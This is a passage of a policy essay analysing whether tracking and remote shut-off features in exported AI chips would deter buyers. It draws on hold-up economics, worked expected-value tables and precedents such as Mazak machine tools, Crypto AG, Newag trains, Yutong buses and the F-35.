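Beijing has more than commercial reasons for wanting self-reliance. Wang and Delach found that Chinese commentators repeatedly warned against depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off, and they cite the sudden H20 ban of April 2025 as the clearest example. Reuters likewise attributed the H200 limits to concern about dependence and did not mention backdoors. Beijing would have feared losing its supply even if it had been certain that the H20 had no backdoor. The accusation most likely reflected a real but secondary worry, which officials found useful because it gave companies a patriotic reason to buy Chinese chips.

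### How a proposal became evidence

Nvidia could probably have restricted the H20 through a signed update, as it could the H100. There is no public evidence that it did so, or that it sold the H20 with a hidden way to track or stop the chip. It is not publicly known what materials Nvidia gave the CAC or whether they satisfied the agency.

Taken literally, the Chip Security Act was poor evidence for the accusation. Members of Congress do not usually try to require a feature they believe chips already have. If anything, the bill suggests that its sponsors thought chips sold before 2025 could not be tracked.

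A buyer who cannot see inside the chip will read the bill as evidence that powerful people in the exporting country want control over exported chips, and so have a motive for a backdoor. Supporters of such controls also tell Congress that the controls would be cheap and quick to introduce because chips already contain much of what is needed. That argument is a good one to make in Washington, but to Beijing it sounds like an admission that Nvidia has the means to control the chips. The hidden trackers suggest that US officials would be willing to act in secret. The buyer still has no proof that anyone has used those means, but a competent backdoor would leave no obvious evidence.

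This reasoning is much stronger for future chips than for the H20. A public campaign for built-in controls makes future chips more likely to have them, and a sensible importer should take that into account before ordering. But the campaign barely changes the odds that engineers had secretly put such controls in the H20, which launched in 2023. The CAC used evidence about what America might do next to raise suspicion about chips that Nvidia had already sold.

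Withdrawing a proposal may not undo the damage it has done. House drafters had probably removed the study of remote disablement from their version of the bill by mid-July 2025, about two weeks before the summons. The CAC still raised remote shut-off and attributed the claim to the experts.

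## Do built-in controls make a promise of access less credible?

China's internet regulator published no proof that the H20 had an off switch, but anyone choosing a future chip has to consider what the exporting country could do with such a switch. Built-in controls could make a promise of access more credible for new chips but less so for those already installed.

### Squeezing a buyer who has already paid

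Economists call this danger the hold-up problem. One side spends money on something that is worth much less outside a particular relationship. The other side then demands better terms, knowing that leaving would now be expensive for its partner. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), who studied contracts between firms, traced the danger to quasi-rents, the extra amount an asset earns in its present use compared with its next best use.

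Suppose a Malaysian cloud company is thinking of buying AI chips for $100 million. It expects them to earn $30 million a year after running costs for five years, or $150 million in total. If the US government attaches a political demand to the sale, the company can decline to buy and keep its $100 million, so it would not accept a demand that would cost it more than its expected profit of $50 million.

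A year after the purchase, the company still has $120 million to earn from the chips. If Washington can shut them off, the company would do better to concede anything worth less than $120 million than to lose them. If Washington can only refuse the next order, the company keeps that income and would concede at most $50 million, the profit on the next purchase.

The exporting country's government would probably want something other than money, such as the removal of a Chinese supplier from the importing country's phone networks. The political scientist Allison Carnegie (2014), in *States Held Hostage*, applied the idea to relations between states. In her account, a political hold-up problem occurs when a state passes up a productive investment because the investment would help another state extract political concessions. The harm can occur without any threat if an importing government never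 builds the data centre because it expects such demands.

### Watching a network and cutting it off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how one state gains this kind of power over others. Farrell and Newman argue that finance and communications tend to concentrate in a few hubs because businesses find it efficient to use the same ones. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can deny other countries the use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

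One of their examples is SWIFT, a system based near Brussels that banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, so a bank that lost access had no comparable alternative. The United States could obtain SWIFT's data and have banks cut off, as long as its European allies agreed.

Location verification is a narrow form of the panopticon effect, since it reveals where chips are but not what they compute. Remote disablement is a form of the chokepoint effect. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman applies the theory to AI chips and calls the two features together "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America".

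According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use a hub only if it has legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that can exercise that control. The United States has that control over AI chips. Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at 70 to 95 percent, and Nvidia holds the signing keys for its firmware and must obey US law.

The US has only some of the institutions it would need to cut other countries off from AI chips. BIS can refuse licences for new chips, and the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department record where they go, but no law sets up a system for shutting off chips abroad. Farrell and Newman found much the same with the internet, where US agencies could collect data from American companies but had no institutions for cutting other countries off.

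The theory fits an ordinary chip poorly, because the chip is a product that its owner can use without going through a hub. Farrell and Newman distinguish power over networks from the simpler power a country has when others depend on its goods. Built-in controls blur that distinction, because a chip that must fetch a licence or answer a landmark server stays tied to a foreign network for as long as its owner uses it. Such a chip is more like a bank's connection to SWIFT than a machine the bank has bought.

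*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) casts doubt on whether US technology controls on China are a good example of weaponized interdependence. It draws on CoCom, the Western system of controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Those controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Some chips get past the present controls too. But this does little to protect an honest importer, whose chips are registered, online and up to date, and so are much easier to shut off than a smuggler's.

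### Four premises and their weak points

The argument that built-in controls weaken an access promise has four premises:

1. If the exporter state refuses new sales, installed chips keep running.
2. Remote disablement would put the installed chips at risk too.
3. Governments are more likely to use a threat that is cheap and precise.
4. Importers foresee this, so they buy fewer chips or put less faith in the promise.

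Refusing new sales can do more harm than the list suggests. The Malaysian company may have built a hall and signed power contracts for three times as many chips as it has, and its engineers may have written all their software for Nvidia's chips. Those investments are vulnerable to hold-up even if nobody can interfere with the installed chips. Still, the company could fill the hall with another maker's chips or rent out the space, and the installed chips would bring in money while it looked for a solution.

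Leaving out built-in controls also protects installed chips less than it may seem to, because the maker can already withhold drivers and security fixes, or sign an update that stops the chips. Kellerman likens this to the F-35 fighter, which reportedly has no kill switch but depends on American maintenance and software. He also cites an August 2020 US rule that threatened Taiwanese and South Korean companies with the loss of American software and equipment if they kept supplying Huawei. The rule badly disrupted Huawei's chip supply.

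Importing countries already face some risk because Washington has these other ways to restrict access, which may limit how much a built-in switch adds to it. But those measures work slowly or, like the Huawei rule, cut off only new chips, whereas a built-in switch could stop installed ones within minutes or days.

A shut-off would also cost the exporter less at first than a refusal to sell. Refusing to sell to the Malaysian company would cost Nvidia $100 million in revenue. Shutting the chips off a year later would cost it nothing immediately, because the company would already have paid. An export rule also usually covers a whole country or company, whereas a withheld licence could stop the machines of a single ministry.

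Using a remote shut-off even once would frighten other buyers, which gives a government good reason not to use it. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains why this should matter to a dominant supplier. In its model, a powerful state threatens to withhold things that other countries need, and those countries can prepare by building substitutes. The state's power rises steeply as it nears control of the entire supply. Falling from 95 percent to 85 percent greatly reduces that power, because the extra 10 percent available elsewhere may be enough for a medium-sized country to resist. Nvidia's market share puts the United States in the range where losing customers would weaken it most.

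The risk of losing future chip sales would probably restrain Washington in an ordinary trade dispute. It might not in a war, when a president could care more about the coming month than about chip sales five years later. Nvidia, not the government making the decision, would lose the customers. If Washington privately threatened to shut off an importer's chips and the importer gave in, other buyers might never find out.

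No public record shows a government remotely shutting off exported AI chips, so importers have to judge from how Washington has used other kinds of economic power. According to Farrell's *The Weaponized World Economy*, Washington has exploited chokepoints in finance, information and technology for over two decades. American policy experts also discuss chips as a source of leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended using them to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". In June 2026 testimony, David Feith called computing power China's "principal chokepoint" in AI.

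Importers have noticed, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai suggests that a country may come to need White House approval to build critical digital infrastructure. But all of these remarks about chips concern access to new chips. They are good evidence that Washington would bargain over future sales, but much weaker evidence that it would threaten chips it had already let a friendly country buy.

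### Can importers buy elsewhere?

The argument's last premise is the easiest to doubt, because there are few substitutes for American AI chips. CSIS warns that tracking requirements could create openings for chipmakers in Europe and Israel that seem more neutral. But those chipmakers would also need competitive chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* put Huawei's output at only 200,000 AI chips a year, when Chinese demand for the H20 alone was an estimated 1.8 million. That comparison dates from 2025, and Transformer reported that China hoped to triple its production of AI chips in 2026.

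Importers that can't find a perfect substitute can still order fewer chips, ask for a lower price, or keep some older machines in reserve for essential services. In Clayton and colleagues' simplest model, by contrast, every country stops using the dominant state's services and relies entirely on its own. But that model concerns financial services and assumes that each country can produce an alternative. Malaysia could build a domestic payment system far more easily than a chip that rivals the H200.

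China is the clearest case of an importer seeking independence. Farrell and Newman write that the initial US decision to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, seems to have prompted China to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. By 2025 US export controls had reduced Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 percent, according to CEPA's *Goodbye Export Controls, Hello Chinese Import Controls*.

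Both examples support the claim that importers respond to coercion, but neither involved a built-in switch. According to Just Security, an online policy journal, export controls have already made the Chinese AI industry less inclined to see American firms as trusted suppliers. A buyer's distrust after a law on built-in controls might therefore come mainly from earlier refusals to sell. Isolating the effect of a switch would require comparing importers that faced similar export rules, some with chips that have a switch and some with chips that don't, and no such comparison exists yet.

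### What a risk of shut-off does to the price

A simple calculation shows how large the fear would have to be before it stopped a purchase. Take the Malaysian company's $100 million order again, and suppose that at the start of each year there is some chance that Washington will shut the chips off for good. If the chance is 10 percent, the company can expect 90 percent of $30 million in the first year, 81 percent in the second, and so on:

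30 × (0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.9<sup>4</sup> + 0.9<sup>5</sup>) = about $111 million

The purchase is still worth making, but the expected profit has fallen from $50 million to $11 million. At a yearly risk of 20 percent, the chips are worth only about $81 million and the company should not buy them. The company breaks even at a yearly risk of about 13 percent.

A yearly risk of 13 percent means roughly even odds that the chips will be shut off within five years. Few friendly governments would expect a risk anywhere near that high from Washington. At a more plausible 2 percent, the chips are worth $141 million to the company, so it would still buy them, but the most it should be willing to pay falls by $9 million. Most importers, then, would respond to the risk of a shut-off by asking for a lower price. Only those with serious reason to fear the United States would refuse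 to buy.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the company were sure the first year would be safe, it could tolerate a risk of about 20 percent in each later year. If it had to earn 8 percent interest on its money, it could tolerate only about 6 percent. Temporary shut-offs would do much less damage than permanent ones. If each lasted a year and the chips then worked again, a 10 percent risk would leave the purchase worth $135 million.

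The calculation also considers only the buyer. If the chips ran a hospital's records or a country's tax system, an outage could cost far more than the chips would have earned. A government might therefore refuse a risk that a cloud company would accept for a small discount.

### When the alternative is no chips at all

The calculation so far assumes that the Malaysian company could buy the same chips without built-in controls. In practice, the sale may depend on a US licence, which Washington can refuse if it can't tell where the chips will end up. The company may therefore be better off accepting chips with built-in controls than going without.

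To include this, multiply the profit from the purchase by the chance of getting a licence:

expected gain = chance of a licence × (value of the chips − $100 million)

Suppose the company has a 40 percent chance of a licence for chips without controls, and those chips carry no risk of shut-off. Its expected gain is 0.4 × $50 million, or $20 million. Chips with a remote shut-off might raise the chance of a licence to 90 percent but carry a 2 percent yearly risk of being shut off, which reduces the gain from a licence to $41 million. The expected gain would then be 0.9 × $41 million, or about $37 million, so the company should prefer the chips with the shut-off.

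The table assumes throughout that built-in controls raise the chance of a licence to 90 percent. A well-connected buyer might already have an 85 percent chance, which gives it an expected gain of $42.5 million without controls. The same switch would leave this buyer worse off.

| Yearly risk of shut-off with controls | Value of the chips | Profit if licensed | Controls help the buyer if its chance of a licence without them is |
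|---|---|---|---|
| None (location check only) | $150 million | $50 million | Below 90 percent |
| 2 percent | $141 million | $41 million | Below 74 percent |
| 5 percent | $129 million | $29 million | Below 52 percent |
| 10 percent | $111 million | $11 million | Below 19 percent |
| 20 percent | $81 million | None; it would not buy | At no level |

Controls help a buyer most when it is on good terms with Washington but has neighbours that Washington suspects of smuggling. Such a buyer may struggle to get a licence under a region-wide rule, yet have little reason to fear a shut-off. A country on bad terms with Washington would probably face a low chance of a licence and a high risk of shut-off, so it could do badly with or without controls. If it could not get chips at all without controls, it should still accept chips with them as long as the risk of shut-off is below about 13 percent.

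Washington's existing ways of restricting access make a shut-off switch somewhat easier for a buyer to accept. Suppose they create a 3 percent yearly risk of losing access even for chips without built-in controls, and a switch would raise that risk to 5 percent. The buyer would then gain from accepting the switch if its chance of getting a licence without one were below 70 percent, compared with a threshold of 52 percent in the table.

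### Who decides how scarce the chips are

Supporters of the Chip Security Act make much the same argument about licences. The CAIS Action Fund says BIS must now choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and larger exports, which let smugglers take more. It argues that location verification could let American companies export more chips without this trade-off. The May 2025 bill includes a finding that chip security mechanisms could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners.

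The case for built-in controls is strongest in countries that face restrictions mainly because chips might pass through them to China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that many buyers in these countries would want a way to prove that they were complying with their licences. Without one, an honest company may lose its supply because a local reseller sent chips to China.

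But the bill does not promise these buyers anything. Senator Cotton's office summarized the original version as requiring yearly recommendations for three years on making export controls more flexible. The June 2026 text, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), calls for a report with "any recommendations" for letting chips with security mechanisms go to more countries. Commerce could recommend no changes, or recommend some and never make them. An importer would have to accept the tracking before finding out whether it led to more licences.

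Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* has the most detailed proposal for rewarding built-in controls. Under rules issued in January 2025 and since rescinded, a company in a partly restricted country could receive up to 1,700 H100s, or equivalent chips, each year without a licence. Burga suggested lowering that limit to 200 for companies in a group of countries that included Malaysia, Singapore and India. They could still receive up to 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. At the $25,000 per chip his figures imply, the features would raise a company's yearly limit from $5 million to $42.5 million worth of chips.

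The companies would therefore have received no more chips with the features than they could already buy without them. Burga acknowledges this and describes the plan as tightening controls on less secure chips only, but adds that other versions could loosen controls overall.

The exporter state also decides how hard it is to buy chips without built-in controls, which seriously weakens the claim that importers gain from them. Suppose the Malaysian company begins with a 90 percent chance of a licence and an expected gain of $45 million. Washington then tightens its rules, cutting the chance to 40 percent and the expected gain to $20 million. If accepting a switch with a 2 percent risk restores the chance to 90 percent, the expected gain rises to $37 million. The company is right to accept the switch, but it is still $8 million worse off than before the rules changed.

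Burga has an encouraging precedent. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Major American cloud companies adopted the standard and now advertise it. But the comparison makes built-in controls look more attractive to customers than they are, because encryption keeps outsiders away from a customer's data, which customers wanted anyway, while a remote shut-off would give an outsider power over the customer's machines.

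### Tracking without a switch

Location verification alone would leave installed chips running, so most of the argument about hold-up doesn't apply to it. In the table, a buyer who faces only a location check gains whenever the check improves its chance of a licence, leaving aside its loss of privacy. Raising that chance from 40 to 90 percent would be worth $25 million to the Malaysian company.

A location check could even make a promise of future sales more believable. Washington might sincerely promise to supply Malaysia and later stop because it suspected smuggling. If honest buyers could show that their chips had not moved, Washington would have less reason to break its promise. This works only if Washington's concern is smuggling, since proof of where the chips are wouldn't resolve a complaint about the buyer's trade policy.

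Tracking could still harm installed chips through the penalties for a failed check. If the US government only refused the owner's next order, the installed chips would be safe. If it put the owner on the Entity List, the owner might lose the American firmware and drivers that its chips need. The risk to an honest company would then depend on how often the system raised false alarms, and on whether the company could correct one before the penalty took effect.

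The location record would also help US officials bargain over new sales. Farrell and Newman observe that information from a hub gives a state an advantage in negotiations. If US officials knew that most of a country's AI chips were four years old, for example, they would know how badly it needed the next shipment and could time their demands accordingly.

Some proposals, such as the geofencing in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would connect tracking directly to a shut-off. Burga's draft rule would let a chip qualify for the higher limit with either location checks or a way to reduce its usefulness, such as a licence that the exporter can revoke, as long as the feature resisted tampering. Under a rule like that, an importer could accept chips that report their location and refuse chips that someone else could shut off.

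### Why an exporter might tie its own hands

Klein and colleagues describe two remedies for hold-up between companies. The companies can merge, which removes any gain from exploiting each other, or they can write a contract. Countries cannot merge, but an importer can get a similar result by making its own chips, as China is trying to do. That is far too expensive for most countries, so their remaining option is some kind of binding agreement.

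A binding American promise never to disable installed chips could serve American interests as well as the buyers', if a model by Clayton and colleagues applies to chips. In the model, a dominant state can become more powerful by committing itself to limit its coercion. Other countries then have less reason to build substitutes, so they remain in its network and it keeps much of its influence. They are better off too, because they keep part of the gains from trade.

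Carnegie offers some evidence that binding rules help. She found that the World Trade Organization increased trade most between politically dissimilar states, which have the most reason to fear being pressured for concessions. Membership also raised investment in fixed capital, which that fear discourages. But the WTO would be a weak guarantee for chip buyers, because its rules let members restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, and national security is Washington's main reason for controlling AI chips.

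## How buyers have reacted to equipment its maker can track or stop

According to the hold-up argument, buyers will order fewer machines or pay less for them if they know that someone abroad can stop the machines. There is no evidence from exported AI chips yet, because no maker is known to have sold one with a remote shut-off. But companies and governments have bought machine tools, trains, buses and fighter jets that suppliers could monitor or disable, or that the buyers suspected they could. Most buyers kept the equipment, and some found ways to limit the supplier's power over it.

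### Locks that buyers knew about

The closest precedent for a geofenced chip is a Japanese machine tool. Japan controls where machine tools go because they cut metal into precise parts, which can include parts for nuclear weapons. In December 2007 the manufacturer Yamazaki Mazak said it had begun installing relocation detectors in every new machine, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007). It wanted to stop owners from reselling the machines to countries and businesses that American and Japanese export laws exclude. If anyone moves a machine, it will not run again until Mazak supplies a unique pass code, according to Vernyi's editorial in the same trade magazine, *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*.

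Mazak went ahead with the detectors even though it expected to lose some sales. Brian Papke, who ran its American subsidiary, said that some customers "may be reluctant to buy" the machines, and accepted that some might think the detectors hurt resale value.

DMG MORI, another large manufacturer, puts GPS-based devices in all its machines. Its *Export Control* describes how the company unlocks the machines. An authorised employee registers the site's coordinates and the name of the colleague who will go there. That colleague takes a new GPS reading on arrival and checks that it matches the registered coordinates. If someone later moves the machine without permission, it stays off.

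The makers tell buyers about these locks. *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a notice from the Japanese builders' trade association JMTBA, shows the warning plate that such machines carry and advises owners to contact the supplier before moving or reselling them. The same advice applies when an owner has to move a machine to escape a natural disaster, or when the owner's own government wants it moved.

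Locks that react when a machine is moved have lasted more than 16 years in an industry where buyers can choose between manufacturers. That is good evidence that a disclosed lock need not ruin an export business, although without sales figures nobody outside Mazak can tell how many customers the company lost because of its lock. The makers say these locks react only to movement, so an owner who leaves the machine in place has little to fear. A government could not use such a lock to stop a factory during a trade dispute, as it could with a kill switch.

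The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and TSMC uses them to produce chips, including Nvidia's. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) reported, citing anonymous sources, that both companies could disable the most advanced machines after an invasion, and that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could do so remotely.

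TSMC seems to have known that ASML could shut off the lithography machines it supplied, and may have welcomed this, since it was meant to stop an invader from using seized machines. TSMC also had no other supplier, because only ASML makes machines that advanced. Importers of AI chips have almost as little choice of supplier, but few would want a shut-off switch in their chips.

### Powers that buyers discovered later

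Polish railways learned that their trains had a lock only when the trains would not start. Newag, a Polish manufacturer, had sold Impuls electric trains to regional operators, including Lower Silesian Railways. After SPS, an independent workshop, serviced some of them, they would not run. Newag blamed a "safety system", but RailTarget reported that Newag's 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS owed a penalty of several thousand zlotys for each day's delay, so it hired a group of hackers, Dragon Sector, to find out what was wrong.

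Dragon Sector read the code in the trains' control computers. It found instructions to lock a train and display false error codes after a certain date, or when the train had not run for a set time. One version contained the GPS coordinates of rival workshops. The hackers also found that a combination of buttons in the driver's cab released the lock. They got the first train running just before Lower Silesian Railways could have cancelled its contract with SPS.

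Newag denies installing any locks, but the evidence against it is strong because other customers had the same trouble. A Warsaw operator told Gizmodo that it had recorded one case matching the hackers' account, and a third operator, Polregio, reported trains that still failed to start. Newag sued the hackers and the workshop for copyright infringement. It also demanded that operators withdraw the unlocked trains, saying they might now be unsafe. 404 Media says Newag could not substantiate that claim.

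If Dragon Sector is right, this was what economists call a hold-up. The operators could have chosen another manufacturer before they bought the trains, but afterwards the locks pushed them towards Newag's own workshops. They escaped by having someone break the locks. The owner of an AI chip would find that much harder, because the chip rejects any firmware that lacks the maker's signature, and there may be no hidden combination of buttons that unlocks it.

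Buyers can see when their equipment has been shut off, but governments that bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG had no such warning when others read their messages. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in equal shares in June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from 1994. The agencies controlled the machines' encryption methods, which let them read much of what customers sent.

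For many years before journalists revealed the company's ownership in February 2020, people had speculated that Western agencies could break its machines' encryption (ScienceBlogs, 2020). Yet the company kept selling them. The historians Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring write that it supplied more than sixty countries, and that keeping the purchase secret helped the agencies retain those customers. Even most employees did not know who owned the company. China and the Soviet Union, which had the most to fear and could build their own machines, never bought any.

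The Crypto AG case is more relevant to secret tracking than to remote shut-off, because customers would notice if their machines were shut down. It also weakens one argument for believing Nvidia's denial of a backdoor, that the company would lose its customers if one were discovered. The Crypto AG operation wasn't discovered for half a century, and by then the CIA had already ended it.

### A bus inside a mountain

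In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses as a precaution. It took them into a mountain to isolate them from outside signals and examined how they communicated. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports the results. The first bus, a three-year-old Dutch model from VDL, could not receive software updates over the air. The second was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer. Yutong could access it through a Romanian SIM card to update its software and diagnose faults.

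That connection gave access to the system controlling the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus. Ruter reported no case of Yutong doing so. It also found that the bus's cameras were not connected to the internet.

Yutong replied that it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the control of the vehicle, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Yutong and Ruter could both be telling the truth, because Yutong described what it does with the connection and Ruter tested what the connection would allow. An importer reading Nvidia's statements about its chips also has to distinguish what Nvidia says it does from what the chips would allow it to do.

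Ruter found that all outside traffic to the Chinese bus's critical systems passed through a single point, which made the bus easy to isolate. It began setting up firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals, so that its engineers could inspect an update before it reached the bus. It also promised stricter security requirements for future purchases, but did not announce that it would get rid of the Chinese buses it already had. In Denmark, where the same type of bus was in service, the operator Movia began reviewing its risk assessments, according to Nordisk Bil.

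A firewall like Ruter's would protect an AI chip from a kill switch that depends on a command. It would not help against an expiring licence, because the chip stops working when no renewal arrives. Delaying an update would help only if the owner could tell what the update did, and chip firmware is much harder to read than the signals to a bus with few connected systems. Ruter expects newer buses to be more integrated and so harder to secure.

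### The F-35 and a switch nobody has found

In March 2025 rumours spread in Europe that Washington could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon office in charge of the aircraft replied, "There is no kill switch" (Fortune, 2025). Among foreign customers, Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft", and the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*.

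These denials are probably true, though officials who have committed billions to the jets also have a reason to reassure voters. Either way, the jets still depend on American upgrades and spare parts, which the US government could withhold. The aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia told OPB (2025) that even if the switch was a myth, the rumours probably showed "an absence of trust".

Portugal and Canada said they were reassessing their options, while Germany had no plans to cancel its order for 35 jets, worth €8.3 billion, according to SOFX. In August, Spain ruled out the F-35 in favour of a European fighter, and Swiss lawmakers called on their government to cancel a $9.1 billion order. But Ma (2025), in *America’s F-35 is stealthy in combat but lights up the radar*, connects these decisions mainly to Trump's trade war. The Swiss lawmakers were responding to a 39 percent tariff. Nobody can say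 how many orders, if any, the F-35 would have lost because of the rumour alone.

Competitors also had an interest in the dispute, because a rumour about a shut-off can help them whether or not the switch exists. *There Is No Kill Switch* reports that on 17 March a labour representative at Airbus's German military aircraft division, which helps build a rival fighter, urged Berlin to cancel its order.

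### What the six cases have in common

| Equipment | Did the buyer know? | Did anyone use it against the owner? | Could the buyer go elsewhere? | What buyers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese machine tools | Yes | Only if the owner moved the machine without permission | Yes, though other builders have similar locks | Enough kept buying for the locks to last |
| ASML's lithography machines | Apparently | No known use | No | No known reaction |
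| Newag's trains | No | Yes, according to the hackers; Newag denies it | Only before buying | A workshop hired hackers to unlock them |
| Crypto AG's cipher machines | No, though many suspected | Yes, for spying | Yes, if they could build their own | Many kept buying for decades |
| Yutong's buses | Of the updates, but perhaps not how far the access reached | No known use | Yes | Ruter isolated the buses and tightened its rules |
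| F-35 fighters | The US and several buyers deny it exists | No known use | Yes, European fighters | Some reconsidered, others kept their orders |

Buyers seldom gave up equipment they already owned, which fits the hold-up argument. Their reactions mostly affected their next orders. The clearest shift to another supplier involved the F-35, where buyers had an alternative and a separate dispute with Washington. The cases give only weak support to the claim that a shut-off alone would drive many buyers away.

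Disclosure seems to have helped the machine-tool builders, but it is not enough by itself. How much the supplier can do probably matters to buyers at least as much as whether it tells them. The Clipper chip, which Nvidia cites as a warning, was also public, yet users distrusted it. It allowed access to private communications, a much broader power than locking a machine when it is moved. Its intended users could also keep using other encryption.

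None of the six cases matches the most important case for AI chips, in which a foreign government could lawfully order the use of a known shut-off switch on equipment that is working well where it is. The ASML case comes closest, but there the buyer and the government fear the same enemy.

News coverage also exaggerates how often buyers turn away. Suppose 1,000 organisations buy equipment that the maker can reach remotely, and 20 of them cut their orders because of that access. If half of those 20 decisions make the news, they produce 10 stories. If 1 percent of the 980 organisations that keep buying as before also make the news, they add about 10 more. Someone who reads all 20 stories will think that half of buyers cut their orders, when only 2 percent did.

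Other gaps hide resistance instead. A ministry that quietly decides never to order a machine also makes no news, and Carnegie's version of the hold-up argument is about such missing investments. A manufacturer that tried a lock, lost customers and dropped it would be easy to overlook beside Mazak. Any list of cases also leaves out secret features that nobody has found.

### Europe and the models that went dark

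In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of AI, though it blocked access to models rather than chips. On 12 June the AI company Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models. To comply, it had to disable both models for every customer, including Americans, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department, which also controls chip exports, had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

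The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around one model's safeguards, but Anthropic thought the evidence was weak. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) calls the brief shut-off a knee-jerk response and argues that Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them.

He is right that this was not coercion, since nobody demanded anything of Europe. But the episode should still worry a cautious importer. Officials acted over a technical concern, without warning foreign customers, and the order applied to every foreign national at once, whereas the hold-up argument assumes a government that weighs a threat and aims it at one country. Anthropic could comply the same day because it ran the models on computers it controlled. Nvidia could not have disabled chips in a customer's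 building unless they already had a remote shut-off.

European governments were anxious before this happened. On 3 June, nine days earlier, the European Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," as quoted in The Next Web's *Europe wants to make sure no one has a kill switch*. *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, from the transatlantic think tank GMF, says the proposal mainly targets dependence on the United States rather than China, and that the June order reinforced the impression that Washington is unreliable.

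Under the European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, public authorities would sort their cloud and AI services into four levels of security. The lowest would require suppliers to keep data in the EU. The highest, which covers defence, would effectively accept only hardware and software that Europeans make and control, according to Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. Nvidia's chips could not meet that standard, regardless of what the company said about remote shut-off switches.

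Europe plans to keep buying foreign equipment for other uses. The Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and much of the new space will probably hold American chips. IMD's *Digital sovereignty is not choosing Washington over Beijing* (2026) puts Europe's imports of those chips at $40 billion. Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* (2026) notes that the drafters weakened a requirement that public bodies buy European, to avoid more friction with the United States. So far, the fear has led to plans to keep foreign suppliers out of the most sensitive work, much like China's warning against using the H20 in government systems.

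Europe has also asked the United States to guarantee its future access to advanced American chips and AI models. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the supply of chips and minerals. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, and his main aim was to get this guarantee. The EU signed, although Reiners reports that Viola came home without even an informal guarantee. Reiners thinks Washington should give one, because its refusal encourages Europeans to look for other suppliers.

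He expects Chinese AI models to benefit, since they are cheaper to run and companies can download them. Once a company has downloaded a model, nobody abroad can take it back, though the company still needs chips to run it. It is much less clear whether Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers are using fears of an American shut-off to win customers.

### Malaysia asks for more information

Malaysia's government has complained that it knows too little about the chips in its territory. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked Washington which companies were importing Nvidia's AI chips. He asked how Malaysia could enforce American rules without knowing who the importers were, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list to enforce* (2026). With the list, officials could record shipments in a public registry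 and check that nobody had re-exported the chips.

In the month before the request, the United States tightened its rules on chips in South-East Asia. By then it had also blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported on 26 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping to the region. Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with the blacklisted companies.

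Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the country would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit, but would not accept conditions that kept China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. He objected to losing Chinese investment, while Johari complained about missing records.

The two men's remarks suggest that a government under suspicion may see a record of chips as useful. They do not show that Malaysia would accept pings or shut-offs, since neither man was talking about those. Johari might welcome location data if his own officials could see it. But Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia announced it the day before, would give the data to customers and probably to Nvidia, with no stated role for the country where the chips are.

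The evidence from the Gulf and India is too limited to support a similar judgement. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026 (Kara, 2026, *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment 'Pax Silica'*). They evidently want a secure supply of American technology, but their membership does not show how much tracking they would accept to get it, or whether they would refuse a chip that Washington could turn off.

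## Could an importer check that a chip has no hidden off switch?

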